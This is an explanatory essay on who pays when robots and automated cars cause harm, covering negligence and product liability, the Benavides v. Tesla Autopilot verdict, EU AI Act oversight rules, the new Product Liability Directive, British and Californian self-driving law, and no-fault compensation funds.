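In a negligence claim, the neighbour must prove that someone owed him a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused his injury. The woman probably did nothing careless, unless she had seen the robot stumble on the stairs before or ignored an instruction to keep them clear. The manufacturer may have been careless if its engineers never tested the robot with a full basket or ignored reports of similar falls in other homes, but the evidence for this is in the company's files. If everyone took reasonable care, his negligence claim fails.

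Product liability depends on the condition of the robot, not the conduct of its maker. In its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida explains that under Florida law the injured person must prove that the manufacturer's product was defective or unreasonably dangerous, that the defect existed when the product left the manufacturer, and that it caused the injury. The defect can be in the design, how the company built that particular unit, or the warnings.

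Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it as intended or in a foreseeable way. Most buyers would expect a robot not to walk into a person on the stairs. Under the risk-utility test, the neighbour must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and that not using it made the robot unreasonably unsafe. He might argue that the robot should have had a second camera above the basket. The manufacturer might reply that no household robot of that year had one, or that it had told users in the manual to keep people off the stairs.

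Under the fullest form of strict liability, the neighbour has to prove only that the robot injured him, not that anyone was careless or that the robot was defective. Common-law courts have long applied this rule to people who keep wild animals, and French law makes the keeper of a thing liable for the damage it does. To identify the keeper, a French court would ask who had the use, direction and control of the robot. The woman chose its tasks, but she could argue that the manufacturer controlled how it moved, since French courts have sometimes distinguished the keeper of a thing's structure from the keeper of its use.

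| Claim | What the neighbour must show caused his injury | Likely defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A failure to take reasonable care | The woman or the manufacturer |
| Product liability | A defect in the robot | The manufacturer |
| Strict liability for keeping the robot | The robot | Whoever counts as its keeper |

Lawyers often call product liability strict as well, because officially it doesn't depend on how careful the maker was. But in practice, asking whether a safer design was reasonable is close to asking whether the engineers should have chosen it. The neighbour may need an expert to answer that question, which could cost more than he would recover in damages for his wrist.

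### The crash on Card Sound Road

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how these rules work when a machine and its human supervisor both fail. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steered and controlled the speed, but McGee was supposed to watch the road. Its cruise control was limited to 45 mph on that kind of road, but he was pressing the accelerator to go 62 mph (100 km/h). He dropped his phone and reached down for it.

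The car drove through a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it gave no audible warning and did not apply its emergency brakes. Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla. McGee settled their claim against him.

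The plaintiffs said Tesla should have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads. The owner's manual restricted Autopilot's steering function to highways and limited-access roads, but McGee could activate it on a rural two-lane road. The plaintiffs' experts said Cadillac already sold a system that worked only on the roads it was designed for. The NTSB had recommended such limits in 2017, after investigating an earlier fatal Tesla crash.

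The plaintiffs also argued that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. In three months McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", each of which disabled Autopilot after repeated inattention. He often got it back by pulling over and shifting into park and then into drive. They faulted the design too because the car had detected the hazards and done nothing about them. On warnings, they said the manual was hard to reach because it was only on the car's touchscreen, and that the name "Autopilot" and Tesla's marketing contradicted it. A Tesla commercial had said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons".

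The plaintiffs therefore argued that Tesla should have foreseen McGee's carelessness. He testified that he knew he was responsible for driving safely but also expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. An injury can have more than one legal cause, so his fault did not rule out Tesla's.

Tesla (2025) argued, in a motion to overturn the verdict, that McGee alone caused the crash. He was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. About a minute earlier, the dashboard had displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake. He admitted that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away and that nothing prevented him from stopping. Drivers without Autopilot also reach for their phones, and some run the same stop sign. The plaintiffs' experts had no study showing that Autopilot made drivers more likely to look away for a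 dropped object.

Tesla also denied that the car was defective. It said that no car available in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that tests of that year's most advanced models confirmed this. The car's automatic brakes were meant for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a car parked off the road. Industry guidance left drivers to decide when to use systems like Autopilot. Each time McGee turned on the steering function, he got a message to keep his hands on the wheel. Tesla thought it had no duty to warn him of a danger as obvious as not looking at the road.

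Tesla also argued that evidence about other crashes, Elon Musk's predictions and its own handling of the crash data had prejudiced the jury. It added that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". It said that if carmakers had to pay whenever a safety feature emboldened such a driver, they might stop adding features that protect everyone else.

Tesla's claim that no car could have stopped is a good answer to the complaint about the brakes, but not to the complaint about unsuitable roads. If Autopilot had been unavailable on Card Sound Road, McGee would have known that he had to steer, and he might have left the phone on the floor. The weakest part of the plaintiffs' case was the claim that he would have behaved differently, which Mary Cummings, one of their experts, conceded was speculative.

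Judge Beth Bloom nevertheless let the jury decide. The plaintiffs had to prove only that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the injuries; they did not have to prove with certainty what McGee would have done. Both experts had explained how a system that seems reliable makes drivers complacent. The same weakness in human attention did little to spread the blame in Tempe, where prosecutors charged only the safety driver.

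### How the award reached $243 million

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed only its share. The jury also awarded punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others.

| | Full amount | Tesla's share |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides Leon's death | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
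| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total Tesla must pay | | $242.6 million |

Tesla had refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million before the trial, according to Fortune (2025). Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

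Tesla's appeal is pending before the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Much of the money depends on how the court interprets Florida's limit on punitive damages, which is three times the compensation. Bloom applied this limit to the full $129 million, which would allow up to $387 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, argues that only Tesla's $42.57 million share should count. That would lower the limit to $127.7 million, reducing the total Tesla owes to about $170 million.

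Tesla wants the punitive damages removed. Florida's highest court has reserved them for manufacturers whose recklessness is comparable to manslaughter, and in 2025 a lower appeals court refused to allow them in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*. Tesla says the facts in *Banner* were essentially the same as those in *Benavides*. The *Benavides* jury evidently took a harsher view of how the company had designed and promoted Autopilot.

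It also mattered a great deal that the victims were bystanders at the roadside. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, most people killed in Autopilot crashes were the drivers. In most American states, a driver who was 67% at fault could recover nothing from Tesla. The same design could therefore cost Tesla $243 million if it killed a bystander and nothing if it killed McGee. Tesla's liability is a poor measure of how dangerous the design was, though the result may be fair to the driver.

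### What European law asks of a robot's maker

The European Union has separate laws on how companies must build robots and on who pays when robots cause harm. Article 14 of the AI Act, which concerns how systems are built, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

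As appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The safe-state requirement covers cases like the half-finished lift. The rule about automation bias is harder to satisfy. A warning on a screen might make a supervisor aware of the bias without helping her resist it.

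A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The woman has no such duty, because the Act does not count people who use AI for private purposes as deployers. A care home using the same robot could have this duty.

In 2026, EU lawmakers postponed Article 14 until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and until 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. They also agreed to regulate machinery mainly through its own legislation, so a robot maker may meet its oversight duties under that legislation instead of directly under Article 14.

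That legislation is the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time to keep it safe. Software that performs a safety function must record data about its safety-related decisions, which must remain available for a year. Authorities use these records to check compliance, and the neighbour would not automatically get them. The regulation also leaves many household appliances to electrical-safety law, and a manufacturer might argue that a laundry robot is such an appliance.

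### The new Product Liability Directive

The neighbour's claim for compensation would come under the new Product Liability Directive. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs earlier ones. The new directive explicitly treats software as a product, whether it comes inside a robot or over the internet, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

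He still has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier in two ways. If he presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must also presume that the robot was defective if any of the following is true:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence
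- the robot breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the injury during foreseeable use

If the robot is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the neighbour needs to show only that a defect, or its causal link to his injury, is likely. The court must then presume whichever he could not fully prove. In every case, the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption, for example with sensor data showing that the neighbour stepped backwards into the robot's path too late for any machine to stop.

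Disclosure would have been relevant to *Benavides*. In October 2025, Bloom sanctioned Tesla over crash data that the company had said did not exist. Electrek reports that she called Tesla's conduct "willful" and "deliberate". Tesla points out that she had rejected a claim before the trial that it withheld evidence in bad faith. Either way, the plaintiffs needed years of litigation and their own experts to reconstruct what the car had detected. A presumption of defect gives a manufacturer a direct reason to hand over its logs, but a person with a broken wrist must still find a lawyer who will ask for them.

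The directive also deals with the learning machines that worried Matthias. A court judging whether a robot is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after the sale. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The manufacturer is also responsible for defects that arise from software updates under its control. It can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but not by showing that competitors built the same thing. Member states may limit this defence.

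Unlike Florida law, the directive also does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim when a third party was partly at fault. On the *Benavides* jury's figures, a manufacturer in Tesla's position would owe the full $129 million in compensation and could then try to recover part of it from the driver. The directive does not provide for punitive damages. It also forbids manufacturers to exclude their liability to victims by contract, so if an owner accepted liability when overriding a robot's refusal, the neighbour could still claim against the manufacturer.

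In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for cases that depend on someone's fault. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's carelessness caused what an AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. If the neighbour thinks the woman was careless, or if a care company was running the robot, he has to rely on national negligence law without that presumption.

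### Who counts as the driver

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car that can drive itself safely and legally, and a company must then take responsibility for how the car drives. While the car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge". She cannot be convicted of speeding or dangerous driving because of what the car does, but she must still wear a seat belt and take over when the car properly signals her to. If nobody in the car has that role, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The government has planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

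This immunity would not have protected McGee, because Autopilot needed his constant supervision and so could not have qualified as self-driving. Marketing may have misled him, and the Act makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself. The Act also requires authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That standard is higher than average human driving, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking for a phone.

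Under an earlier British law, passed in 2018, if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was legally responsible, such as the manufacturer. The victim does not have to find a defect in the software. A similar law for household robots would help the neighbour a great deal, but few people insure a robot as they do a car.

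California requires a company to get a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run cars without drivers, and another from the state's utilities regulator to charge passengers. The company must also show that it could pay at least $5 million in damages. Since July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. Civil claims mostly follow the ordinary rules of negligence and product liability. California therefore has no single rule that moves responsibility from a user to a company as the British Act does, though a passenger in a driverless taxi is not the driver in any case.

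The DMV can change a permit quickly. In November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. On 11 November the DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said nobody was hurt at the construction site. It also paused freeway driving in its other markets, although the order covered only California. The ban was the second halt to its freeway rides in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

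Waymo then issued two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, which appears to be its whole fleet. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that one concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo recorded eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. For now, it is keeping the cars off freeways. The other recall concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand, and Waymo was still working on a remedy at the end of November. School-bus violations continued after an earlier recall, which suggests that an update may not solve the problem at once.

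The DMV could act without waiting for an injury or establishing who was at fault. It acted within days, while *Benavides* is still on appeal more than seven years after the crash. But quick action can also be wrong. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that holds on freeways, some passengers who switch to human-driven cars may be less safe. The DMV still had a good reason to act, because a low overall crash rate does not remove the danger to construction workers in a lane that the cars keep entering.

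### Whether guaranteed payment makes makers careless

A compensation fund for robot accidents could pay the neighbour without a lawsuit. Every manufacturer would contribute, and he would only have to prove that a robot injured him. New Zealand has run a much broader public scheme since 1974. It supports people injured in accidents regardless of who was at fault, and in return they generally cannot sue for compensation.

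The usual objection to such a fund is that it weakens the incentive to prevent accidents. Suppose a second camera costs $20 per robot and prevents one injury for every 1,000 robots, and each injury costs $50,000. The camera then saves an average of $50 per robot. A manufacturer that pays for its own accidents has a financial reason to fit it. If every manufacturer pays the fund the same amount per robot, a company that fits the camera spends $20 per robot, but most of the $50 saving goes to its competitors. Insurance has the same weakness if careful and careless companies pay the same premium.

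Supporters of funds and insurance reply that companies need not contribute equally. If each company's payments rise and fall with the injuries its own robots cause, the manufacturer recovers its $50 through lower payments and so fits the camera. A fund can also pay victims first and then recover the money from a company that broke safety rules, much as British insurers can with automated cars. Regulators can also require the camera directly. Lawsuits are an imperfect deterrent too, since many injured people never sue.

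This reply works best once robots have been in use long enough to show which models are dangerous. An insurer has little evidence about a new robot, and a single software update can make the old evidence misleading. Research on car insurance gives the critics some support. In 2001, J. David Cummins and colleagues found that American states with no-fault car insurance had higher rates of fatal accidents, though other researchers have found no such effect. Removing liability could matter more for robot manufacturers than for drivers, because drivers also have their own safety to think about, while a manufacturer does not get hurt when its robot falls on someone.

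Tesla and its supporters fear that liability deters too much. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce calls the *Benavides* verdict an "innovation tax" and suggests that Tesla might have reduced its exposure by leaving out driver assistance. This concern has some merit, because a company may have to compensate the people its feature harms, but the bystanders it protects don't pay the company for their safety. The argument is less convincing for Autopilot, because Tesla could have kept the feature and restricted it to suitable roads. Liability for a danger that a company could have avoided at little expense encourages it to make that change, provided the damages are roughly in line with the harm.

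### Blame and explanation after payment

The neighbour may still want to know why the robot walked into him and whether anyone did wrong, even after someone has paid for his lost wages. Liability without fault is useful because it can settle the payment without answering either question. Danaher argued, in discussing the retribution gap, that compensation may also leave a wish for punishment unsatisfied.

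In Florida, the percentages of fault that a jury assigns to McGee and Tesla determine how much each owes, so they are not just a judgment of how much blame each deserves. Moral responsibility, unlike these percentages, need not add up to 100%, as Kiener argues. Awarding punitive damages comes closer to condemnation, but the damages fall on a company, and shareholders bear much of the cost whether or not they had anything to do with the design.

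Criminal law can hold particular people or companies responsible, but only for conduct it has defined in advance. The British Act makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information about an automated vehicle or give false information, with heavier penalties if this causes death or serious injury. Some of the blame can therefore fall on the company that made the decisions, as well as on the person in the car, but no one is guilty of these offences if everyone was honest and careful.

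Explanation is easier to provide. The *Benavides* trial made public how often Autopilot had cut out on McGee and what the car had detected before the crash. If Tesla had accepted the $60 million settlement offer, the plaintiffs would have received more than Tesla's present share of the compensation, and much sooner, but the public might have learned far less. An accident investigation can explain a crash without a trial. The NTSB investigates some crashes in the United States, and the British Act provides for inspectors who look for the causes of automated-vehicle incidents without assigning blame.

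Few countries have anything similar for household robots, and a national inspector would probably not investigate a broken wrist. A compensation fund could partly fill that role by requiring manufacturers to hand over the robot's records and by sending the injured person a plain account of the cause. The neighbour would then learn that the basket had blocked the camera, and the manufacturer would have to tell him whether it had known this could happen.
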